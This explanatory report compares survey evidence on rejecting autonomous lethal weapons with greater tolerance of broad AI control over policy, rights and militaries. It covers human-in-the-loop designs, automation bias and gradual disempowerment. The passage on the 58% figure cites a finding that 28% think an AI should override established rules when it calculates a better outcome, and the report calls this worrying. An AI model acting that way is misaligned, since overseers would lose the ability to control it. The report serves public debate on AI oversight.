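# Why people reject AI decisions to kill yet tolerate wider AI control: evidence, explanations and consequences for regulation and oversight

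## What are narrow AI autonomy and broad AI control, and why do they seem to conflict?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) varies with the kind of decision an AI system would make. In a February 2026 Morning Consult poll, 79% of US adults said the final decision to use lethal force should always rest with a human. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, commissioned the poll and reported the result in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Almost four months earlier, in a survey published by Rasmussen Reports, 41% of likely US voters under 40 said they would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% opposed the idea (*Toplines*, 2025).

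The two figures can't be subtracted from each other or treated as the opinion of a single public, because the pollsters asked different groups different questions. Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults of all ages online. Rasmussen interviewed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online, for a poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. Rasmussen's question first reminded respondents that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, and asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve.

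Still, the two answers seem to conflict. Whoever controls most public policy also decides when police officers may shoot and which treatments public insurance covers. An AI system with that authority would make life-and-death decisions for many people at once, or write the rules under which others make them. A person who insists that a human decide every shot would seem to have at least as much reason to object to the AI legislature as to the armed drone.

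### From advice to full autonomy

Narrow AI autonomy means an AI system making one kind of decision, such as whether to fire a weapon, without a human approving it. Broad AI control means AI shaping or making decisions across whole institutions, such as government, the economy or the armed forces. Both involve delegation, which here means handing a task or decision to an AI system. Delegation comes in degrees, so a respondent may welcome an AI system as an adviser but not as a commander.

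Engineers have graded degrees of autonomy for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels named after the user's remaining role, from lowest to highest autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For polls about weapons and government, a coarser scale is enough, running from decision support through a human in the loop to full autonomy.

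In decision support, AI supplies analysis, options or recommendations while a human formally decides. A military example is software that identifies potential targets for future air strikes, one of six uses that Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, put to 9,000 respondents in nine countries. In welfare offices, some Swedish municipalities use a software "robot" that does part of the investigation when someone applies for social assistance and then proposes a decision. Social workers may review the proposal, according to Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*. If they seldom did, the software would in effect be making the decisions.

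With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The US arms company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets by themselves. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on whether an Altius engages a target it has found, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Nevada's employment agency has adopted a similar arrangement for unemployment benefit appeals. A Google-run AI tool reviews the evidence from the hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must then sign, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The contract required a success rate of 90%, as judged by state workers, so referees have to catch the remaining errors.

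At full autonomy, nobody approves the individual decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, a definition close to the one in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, which hunts for enemy radar, arguably already met the department's definition in the early 1990s.

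Automated decisions by Swedish agencies are the civilian counterpart. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) covers decisions made by computer on parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits for drivers. The auditors found that efficiency had improved but that control and follow-up were inadequate. *Getting people involved in welfare automation* (2025), a brief from the AUTO-WELF research project in eight European countries, describes welfare systems ranging from fixed decision trees to large language models. Not all of these are AI in the current sense, but they all raise the same question of who decides.

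Real systems do not always fit on one step. An arrangement that specialists call a human "on the loop" falls between approval and full autonomy: the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. It can also be hard to tell whether a human selected the target. American policy counts a weapon as only semi-autonomous if an operator has picked the target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm that is sent to strike such a formation but finds on arrival that the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a human has still chosen them.

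The same machine can also have different levels of autonomy depending on its orders. Anduril's drones could carry out a whole mission alone, and requiring an operator's consent is a choice about how to use them. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since even a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Someone who rejects autonomous weapons is therefore objecting to what the machines are allowed to do, and may not object to the machines themselves.

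American policy grants that permission more readily than many people think. The Pentagon directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons. It does not require a human in the loop. Many people believe it does, a misreading that Horowitz (2025) set out to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The 79% in the Morning Consult poll wanted a stricter rule than current policy.

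Human approval may also provide little control. Meaningful human control means control by a person who understands the system, can intervene in time and can be held responsible. A tired official who clicks "approve" all day may meet none of these conditions despite being formally in the loop. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that reviewers of the state's benefit appeals could trust the AI's ruling too much.

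### How far a decision reaches and how easily people can picture it

The ladder describes who decides, but not the decision's reach or vividness, which people often conflate when discussing AI risk. A decision's reach is bounded if it affects one target or one claim, and broad if it affects a whole institution. Its vividness is how easily people can picture the decision and its consequences.

Reach and autonomy can come apart. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can use nothing but a calculator yet runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. An AI system that merely advises every ministry would likewise have great reach and, on paper, no autonomy at all. Reach and vividness are just as separable, which gives four combinations:

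| | Vivid | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | A drone strike | A routine insurance denial |
| **Broad** | A sudden AI takeover | Slow dependence of institutions on AI |

A drone strike has a place, a time and a victim, and there is often footage. An insurance denial also affects a particular person and can deprive them of medical treatment, but it arrives as a letter, so there is little for the news to show. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, which is hostile to Nevada's own AI tool, cites lawsuits against the US insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna over algorithmic denials of medical claims. Doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each denial. If the allegations are right, there was a human in the loop but no meaningful human control.

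Sudden AI takeover is a familiar subject in films and, lately, in ordinary political argument. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the complaint that recent talk of AI doomsday distracts from the AI weapons already killing people. The dispute is over which danger deserves attention first, and both dangers are easy to picture.

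Slow dependence is much harder to imagine. AUTO-WELF found that many welfare caseworkers lose knowledge of their own field as automated systems enter their work, while the people whose benefits are at stake often do not know which systems are in use. There is no single day on which an office becomes unable to work without the software. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes relying on AI for benefit appeals, said of this process, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The gradual disempowerment hypothesis takes this worry further, holding that step-by-step replacement of people by AI could end human influence over society without any sudden takeover.

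Whether an AI's authority is bounded or broad depends partly on whether one counts single decisions or all of them together. Denying one insurance claim is a small matter, but an insurer that lets software settle nearly all its claims has given it control over much of the business, possibly one claim at a time.

People firmly object to the drone strike but seem to let slow dependence on AI happen, which appears contradictory. Rasmussen's question is an imperfect guide to how people view slow dependence. It described broad control with no victim to picture, but it also presented that control as an open transfer of power that respondents could refuse. Dependence that builds up office by office may never be proposed to anyone. The 41% is therefore evidence about broad AI control in general, and only indirect evidence about slow dependence.

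### What it means to accept AI

Acceptance can mean endorsing a proposal, tolerating a practice, or actually relying on AI. The 41% in Rasmussen's poll endorsed a proposal, which is the strongest statement of opinion of the three, but the proposal was hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing by endorsing it.

Not objecting to a use of AI is weaker than actively supporting it. Political scientists call public opinion a "permissive consensus" when it leaves leaders free to act without demanding that they do so. Jungherr and colleagues use the phrase in their study of military AI, where they asked respondents how appropriate they found each use. Respondents could find a use appropriate without being willing to campaign for it. The researchers concluded that opinion was conditionally permissive, with unease concentrated on fully autonomous lethal force.

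People may rely on automated systems without having any opinion of them. The Swedish National Audit Office reported that computers commonly make official decisions in Sweden, and a parent who receives benefit that way has relied on automation, knowingly or not. Nevada does not ask for consent before sending an appeal through its AI tool. People may also rely on systems they dislike. Many people in the AUTO-WELF countries, including some of the most disadvantaged, find digital self-service and chatbots burdensome, and their trust in welfare institutions erodes. Evidence that people use AI or are subject to it therefore does not show that they approve of it.

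### Four ways both findings could hold

Several reasons could explain why people reject lethal machines yet tolerate wider AI control, and more than one may apply.

Different people may hold the two views. If both figures had come from one population, between 20% (79 + 41 − 100) and 41% of people would hold both. They came from two populations, so even the lower bound is only suggestive. A survey would need to ask the same respondents both questions to measure the overlap.

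Differences between the questions may produce the contrast. Answers depend heavily on what respondents compare AI with, such as their current politicians or an ideal official. Rasmussen's preamble mentioned disappointing politicians, while Morning Consult's question on lethal force offered a human as the alternative without mentioning that humans can make mistakes when they shoot. The questions also assumed AI of different quality. In the same Morning Consult poll, 75% said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight, whereas Rasmussen asked about an AI that had continued to improve. The gap might narrow if both questions assumed the same AI and the same human alternative.

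A third possibility is that a killing by a machine may provoke a moral reaction that a change in how ministries work does not, even where the change affects more lives. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggests something similar within military AI. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle tended to reject fully autonomous lethal force, but this opposition had little bearing on views of the other military uses, where general beliefs about the benefits of AI mattered most. If people react more strongly to a killing because it is easier to picture, then making broad control easier to picture should make people like it less.

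Or people may have good reasons to treat the cases differently. Death is irreversible, while a legislature can repeal a bad policy and an agency can correct a wrong benefit decision. This argument depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Where people have that ability, someone could consistently accept AI in administration while forbidding it to kill. But people cannot easily challenge a system they do not know exists, and AUTO-WELF found that many of Europe's automated welfare systems are invisible to the people they affect.

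## How strongly do people reject machines that decide to kill?

Most people reject weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and did so before the present boom in AI. Ipsos, a polling company, asked adults in many countries the same question in early 2017, late 2018 and the winter of 2020–21. It told them that the United Nations was reviewing weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Opposition was 56% in 2017 and 61% in 2018 (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…*, 2019). In the 2020–21 round, an average of 61% across 28 countries were against and 21% in favour (Ipsos, *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021).

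Human Rights Watch commissioned the two later polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. The wording was still fairly neutral, although the preamble mentioned the weapons' "moral implications". Countries differed widely, with 76% of Swedes against and 56% of Indians in favour. The figures are also getting old, and Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) announces a more recent survey on the subject, of 20,025 adults in 27 countries, for another sponsor, Lex International.

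In the 2020–21 round, opponents could give several reasons for their view. Of these opponents, 66% said that allowing machines to kill crosses a moral line. But 53% worried that nobody would be accountable, and 42% feared technical failures. Clearer law might address the worry about accountability, and better engineering might address the fear of technical failures, so some of the opposition could in principle weaken.

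Majorities were at least as large in American polls from 2026. In the ITIF poll, 79% wanted a human to take every final decision on lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% would research them without deploying them and 13% opposed even the research. When the pollsters described research as a way to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it, 71% agreed that it should continue even if the country never deployed the weapons. Most respondents therefore objected to the use of these weapons but were willing to let their government learn how to build them.

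Respondents to that poll were about as worried about autonomous weapons as about the other five scenarios on the list. About 54% were "very concerned" about weapons that fire without human involvement, compared with 53% to 56% for the others, which included misinformation and government surveillance. People treat killing by machine as a special case when they say what they would permit, but it hardly stands out among their worries.

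The size of the majority also depends on the wording. Nine days after the ITIF poll, Morning Consult interviewed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on AI (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Three quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". Asked whether military policy should require a human operator to approve a killing, 73% said it should and about one in eight said it should not. But when asked whether AI weapons should ever be free to "decide on their own when to take a human life", only 57% disagreed and 29% agreed.

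That last question was clumsy. It began "Do you believe", but the answer options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the word "ever" invites people to think of exceptions. Even so, the majority in the same sample was 57% or 75%, depending on the wording. The sponsor's announcement, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), reported the 75% but not the 29%. Both polls took place during the public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, although 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

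### Six military uses in nine countries

The nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues can show whether people dislike military AI in general or only one use of it, which a single question about killer robots cannot. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 adult internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States between 28 January and 2 March 2026. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, where two of the three researchers work, paid for the survey.

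Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The researchers chose the six to combine different levels of lethality and automation. The table lists each use, slightly shortened, with the simple average of the nine country means.

| Researchers' category | Non-lethal use | Mean | Lethal use | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes | 5.05 |
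| Human in the loop | AI analyses combat information and recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | AI suggests attack options from real-time data during combat | 4.92 |
| Autonomous | AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | AI defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 |

The autonomous weapon was rated lowest in every country. Moving from "human in the loop" to "autonomous" lowered ratings by less than a tenth of a point for non-lethal uses, but by about four tenths for lethal ones. Ratings therefore fell most when automation and lethality were combined, which a dislike of either one alone would not explain.

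The survey items fit the grid's categories only loosely, however. The systems that recommend evacuation routes or suggest attack options give advice, but neither description mentions a person who must approve anything. The item about jamming drones leaves open whether an operator supervises them. Only the last weapon's description explicitly rules out a human. Some of the drop may therefore come from the words "without human intervention", which might have lowered the rating of the jamming drones too. Respondents also did not rate a weapon that finds its own target and then waits for permission to fire, which is the arrangement most Americans in the Morning Consult polls wanted.

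The drop in the weapon's rating varies by country. The last column of the next table shows agreement, again from 1 to 7, with a statement that machines should never "make decisions about life and death without human control".

| Country | AI identifies air-strike targets | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
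| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Only the British mean for the autonomous weapon falls below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the middle as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. This makes little difference because the other eight means are all above 4.) On this measure, the least popular use of military AI is still mildly acceptable on average in eight of the nine countries, which is hard to reconcile with the 61% opposition that Ipsos found.

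Part of the explanation is that divided opinion can produce an average near the middle. American answers about the autonomous weapon had a mean of 4.31 and a standard deviation of 1.97, close to the 2.0 that an even spread over all seven options would give. Many Americans therefore found the weapon quite inappropriate, and many others found it quite appropriate. Opinion in Taiwan was more uniform, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

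The survey also asked about a weapon that is relatively easy to accept. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield, where civilians are presumably few. They acknowledge that this differs from the offensive weapons at the centre of the debate, and they expect an offensive version to bring out principled opposition more strongly. An offensive version would probably also get a lower average rating.

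Respondents could also answer "cannot assess", and the share who did ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Of the 9,000 respondents, 1,097 rated none of the six uses. People with stronger principled opposition to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none, so the published means probably make the public look somewhat more favourable than it is.

The last column of the table is the most surprising, because the same people who on average gave the autonomous weapon a passing mark also agreed strongly that no such machine should exist. More of them also had a view on the principle. In the United States, 928 of 1,000 responded to the statement about life and death, but only 779 rated the weapon. People seem to find it easier to endorse a rule than to apply it to a particular machine defending their own side. Polls about the rule will find more opposition than polls about the machine,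 and neither kind is wrong.

### What goes with support and opposition

Jungherr and colleagues then asked which other attitudes are associated with support for military AI. They used regression, which estimates how much ratings differ between people who differ in one attitude but are alike in the others. To make the attitudes comparable, they expressed each in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that someone one standard deviation above average on an attitude rates military AI half a point higher on the seven-point scale.

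| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal weapon only |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Readiness to use military force | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Belief that AI is risky | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Three statements measured principled opposition: the one about life and death, one saying that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and one calling their use morally unacceptable. For the six uses together, the coefficient was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. For the autonomous weapon alone, it was −0.17, clearly negative but modest. The researchers had not planned this second analysis when they registered the study. They ran it to check whether the combined index was hiding an effect.

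Belief in AI's benefits mattered far more, even for the autonomous weapon. Four statements measured this belief. They concerned economic growth, political parties' communication with voters, threats to humanity's survival, and governments' ability to plan and manage crises, but none mentioned the armed forces. People who expect AI to improve the economy and government are thus also more likely to accept it on the battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI shapes opinion on its military use. That may be true, but they measured beliefs only once, and a general liking for new technology could explain both the belief in AI's benefits and the acceptance of its military use.

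The principle may matter more than its small coefficients suggest, because a regression of this kind explains why people differ from one another. An objection that nearly everyone shares can lower everyone's rating and still have a small coefficient. This probably explains part of the result for the autonomous weapon, since agreement that machines should never decide on life and death averaged 6.0 across the nine countries. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because respondents disagreed about the other two statements, especially in China and the United States.

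People who see AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had expected them to be warier. For the autonomous weapon, this link was about as strong as the link between principled opposition and lower support. The risks included mass unemployment, loss of control over our lives as AI takes over decisions, and threats to humanity's existence.

Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may also assume that hostile states will use it, and so want their own army to have it. Or a high risk score may mean only that someone considers AI a powerful technology, for good and ill. It is also possible that some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make unrelated answers rise together and mask part of the effect of principled opposition. A one-time survey cannot establish which explanation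 is right, but it shows that worrying about AI and wanting to keep it out of the armed forces are different attitudes.

The evidence on age is mixed. In the 2020–21 Ipsos poll, opposition was 54% among people under 35 and 69% among those aged 50 to 74. In the nine-country study, however, older people were slightly more favourable to the autonomous weapon when the regression controlled for their other attitudes.

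### When people change their minds

Mentioning rivals raises support for AI weapons, which is consistent with rivals being part of the reason worried people support military AI. Gallup polled 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on AI and national security. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that the share who "strongly" supported the weapons about doubled, to 25%.

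The pattern dates back to at least August 2018, when the Washington think tank Brookings asked 2,000 adult internet users about AI for warfare. 45% thought the United States should develop it if adversaries were already doing so, 25% disagreed, and the rest had no opinion.

Both questions were about developing weapons, so neither result means that half of Americans would let a machine decide to kill. A person can favour development while insisting that a soldier approve each shot. The 71% in the ITIF poll who wanted research to continue whether or not the weapons were ever deployed took a similar position.

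Political scientists have disagreed for a decade about what such shifts mean. Charli Carpenter had found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons, and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution. Michael Horowitz then repeated a version of the question, but asked some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Opposition fell, and Horowitz concluded that it was "contextual". In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that the respondents had changed their answers only after this priming. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that opinion researchers routinely use such experiments, for instance on drones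 and torture.

Carpenter's question shows what people think when nobody has made a case to them, while Horowitz's shows what they might accept after hearing one. Opinion of the first kind has some legal relevance, since the Martens clause in the law of war appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. But a government that wants these weapons will certainly argue that they save soldiers' lives, so Horowitz's question is the better guide to how opinion would hold up in a real political debate, provided that respondents also hear from the other side.

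In a later paper, *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) divide opponents' reasoning into four kinds, based on whether people hold their view as a moral conviction and whether they care about what the weapon inherently is or what it does. In an early draft, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) called these kinds moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology scepticism.

Someone who reasons from moral instinct would presumably reject even a weapon that never made a mistake, because a machine would still be doing the killing. Someone concerned with moral outcomes might object to autonomous weapons just as firmly because they could kill civilians, but would have reason to reconsider if the weapons turned out to spare them. So some of the 66% of opponents in Ipsos's poll who spoke of a moral line might change their minds. Horowitz and Maxey used two waves of a large American election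 survey and found that moral conviction was common but opposition was mixed, with some people's views depending on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

Most of these experiments had American respondents, and many described terrorist targets, which may have made respondents more likely to approve. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested both points in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They varied what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected support in a similar way in all four countries, so conditional opposition is evidently not peculiar to Americans. The identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China, which is consistent with the nine-country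 study, where respondents in China and Taiwan rated the autonomous weapon most favourably.

It is still unclear how many opponents of autonomous weapons would reject them however large the improvement they offered. An experiment registered in May, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), should help answer this. Participants state how large an improvement they would need before supporting autonomous weapons or, in another group, AI judges. Those who name no figure are objecting on principle, and comparing the two groups should show whether such objections are particular to killing.

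Opposition can persist after people hear both sides. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a briefing and the best arguments for and against a proposal, which experts from each camp have checked, before asking for their opinion. In its survey of 1,202 US adults in the summer of 2025, between 60% and 64% found the arguments for autonomous weapons convincing, including that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments against them convincing. After considering both sides, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The figure was 81%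 in 2024.

This result is consistent with the Gallup poll taken three months earlier, although the two seem to conflict. A treaty would also bind rivals, which would remove the reason that moved Gallup's respondents. A person can coherently want nobody to have these weapons and also want them if the enemy does. That person's objection is real, but it depends on other states signing.

### From choosing the target to killing

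People also object less when the AI's part ends before the killing begins. In the nine-country study, respondents gave AI that identifies targets for air strikes an average rating of 5.05, almost the same as AI that controls drones to jam enemy radios (5.10), although air strikes kill people and jamming usually does not. In Germany, Spain and Taiwan, the target-finding system scored slightly higher than the jamming drones. The weapon that fires by itself scored lower than the target-finding system in every country, by 0.32 points in Taiwan and 0.78 in the United Kingdom.

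Principled objectors made the same distinction. The coefficient of principled opposition was −0.08 across the three lethal uses. It was −0.17 for the autonomous weapon alone, so the average for the other two must be only about −0.04. The people who hold most firmly that machines should never decide on life and death were thus barely more critical than others of AI that draws up the list of whom to bomb. For the non-lethal uses, the coefficient was slightly positive.

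Americans hold similar views on AI in intelligence work. In the Gallup poll, 41% thought AI would help detect military threats, and more people expected it to improve intelligence analysis than to harm it. Many respondents had no opinion.

Respondents may have tolerated this use of AI because the item about air strikes mentioned "potential targets" and they pictured an analyst who examines each one carefully and removes the mistakes. On that assumption, a human still decides, and the target list raises no question of principle. But the description did not specify how long the analyst has, how many targets arrive in a day or how often the analyst rejects one. Interviewing ended on 2 March 2026, so most respondents had answered before they could read reports about AI-enabled target selection and civilian deaths in that year's air strikes on Iran. The three quarters of Americans who told Morning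 Consult a few days later that they wanted "meaningful human judgment" were asking for more than formal approval, and some of them might well object to a target list that nobody had time to check.

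## Do people accept AI control over government and society?

Opinion on broad AI control is harder to measure than opinion on autonomous weapons because it changes so much with the options pollsters offer. About two in five younger American voters say they would support handing most policy decisions to an advanced AI system. Yet fewer than one in 25 people surveyed around the world chose an AI that decides for them when they could instead choose one that helps them decide.

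### Proposals to hand over power

The strongest evidence of acceptance is the Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,496 likely voters under 40. After its question on public policy, the poll presented two further proposals. One would revise the US Constitution to give an advanced AI "the authority to determine the rights that belong to individuals and families", including rights to speech, religious practice and property. The other would give AI control of all the world's largest militaries, with the aim of "reducing the number of people who die from war". Like the policy question, both assumed that AI continues to improve and opened with a problem that people might want fixed. The constitutional proposal began with discontent with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, and the military one with the fighting in Ukraine and elsewhere.

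| Proposal | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most public policy | 20% | 21% | 15% | 34% | 10% |
| AI determines people's rights | 15% | 21% | 18% | 38% | 9% |
| AI controls the largest militaries | 15% | 20% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

More people opposed AI control than supported it in all three cases. On public policy, 49% opposed it and 41% supported it. On each of the other two, 56% opposed it, while 36% and 35% supported it. Opponents also felt more strongly. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 14 points on policy and by 25 points on the militaries.

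Support for AI command of the largest armies was only six points lower than support for AI control of policy. This is odd given the polls on weapons, since such an AI would have authority over a great many killings. The promise of fewer deaths may explain the small gap. The question also left open who would decide on each shot, so some supporters may have imagined an AI that keeps armies from fighting at all.

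Support varied by sex, age and ethnicity. Rasmussen Reports found that 46% of men and 37% of women would let AI control most policy. Support for AI control of the militaries was 40% among voters aged 18 to 24 and 30% among those aged 35 to 39. Support for letting AI determine people's rights was 29% among white voters, 46% among black voters and 50% among Hispanic voters. If support keeps falling with age, a poll of all American adults would have produced lower figures.

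Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, said the results showed an emerging "AI strong man mentality". In his view, young people think their institutions are so broken that AI could hardly do worse. That is plausible, but supporters were not asked for their reasons in any of the three questions.

An older survey, which IE University in Spain ran in 11 countries in 2021, found even more support. It found that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing "parliamentarian seats with AI algorithms", compared with 31% of Britons. The university's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, has a headline that goes further than that result. The quoted wording could mean giving algorithms only some of the seats, which would be far from government by AI. A third of Europeans also said they would rather have an algorithm than a civil servant decide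 on their welfare payments or on a visa to work abroad.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. Europeans gave them after a year of lockdowns and before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few people had talked to a capable AI system. The university writes new survey questions each year and did not ask about parliamentary seats in 2025, so it is unknown whether half of Europeans would still agree.

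### What the 58% measures

The newer *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, which would also put a majority behind AI. The index comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say over AI. Every other month, CIP surveys about 1,000 people around the world in what it calls Global Dialogues.

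The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has used the same figure for a second claim. Its review of the year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The difference matters because the first claim concerns trust in a product that people already use, while the second would mean that most people expect AI to do a politician's job better than politicians do.

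Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of 1,052 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports the same figures, which seem to come from the fourth Global Dialogue, in May 2025. But only 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

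CIP's other accounts also give a figure well below 58% for the question about decisions. *How the World Lives with AI* and an article by Agnew, CIP's research director, give 37%, and *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three rounds, gives 38%. The review of the year therefore most likely attached the figure for trust to the wrong question. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* had already mixed up the two questions, placing a heading about trusting chatbots more than representatives above a paragraph about AI making better decisions. The word "local" in the review might refer to a separate question, but none of these other accounts mentions one.

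Even the claim about trust goes a little beyond the data. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust elected officials, at least 30% (58 − 28) must trust the chatbot but not the officials. The 58% also includes anyone who trusts both equally, so the share who trust chatbots *more* could be well below 58%, and the two totals alone are not enough to calculate it.

Trusting a chatbot also doesn't mean wanting it in government. In surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, only family doctors and public research institutions were trusted more than chatbots. Yet few people would want a doctor to write laws just because they trust that doctor. About 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies behind them, and handing policy to a commercial AI system would mean relying on both.

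The better evidence for acceptance is thus that about 37% of respondents say AI could make better decisions than their representatives. This share has been fairly stable, at 36.6% in the ninth round in 2026. The question compares AI with the politicians people have, so someone with a low opinion of them can agree without thinking highly of AI. In one of the 2025 rounds, the Collective Intelligence Project also found that 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. This is more worrying because the AI would decide when the rules stop applying to it.

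### Majorities against AI that decides

Other surveys found clear majorities against AI in government. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults, recruited through a random sample of home addresses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports what role they thought AI should play in ten areas. For "making decisions about how to govern the country", 60% chose no role at all, 23% a small role and 4% a big one. Most of the rest were unsure.

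Most of Pew's respondents wanted AI to play no role in governing. They could have chosen "a small role", which could include forecasting tax revenue for the finance ministry, so they were rejecting more than rule by AI. Governing was less popular than every other use on the list except matchmaking and advice about faith in God. It was well behind selecting jurors, where 33% accepted some role for AI.

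Pew's survey is better suited than Rasmussen's to measuring what Americans in general think, because it covers adults of all ages and its question did not begin with a complaint about politicians. Pew also did not ask people to assume that AI would improve, so its survey cannot show how many would change their minds if AI did improve.

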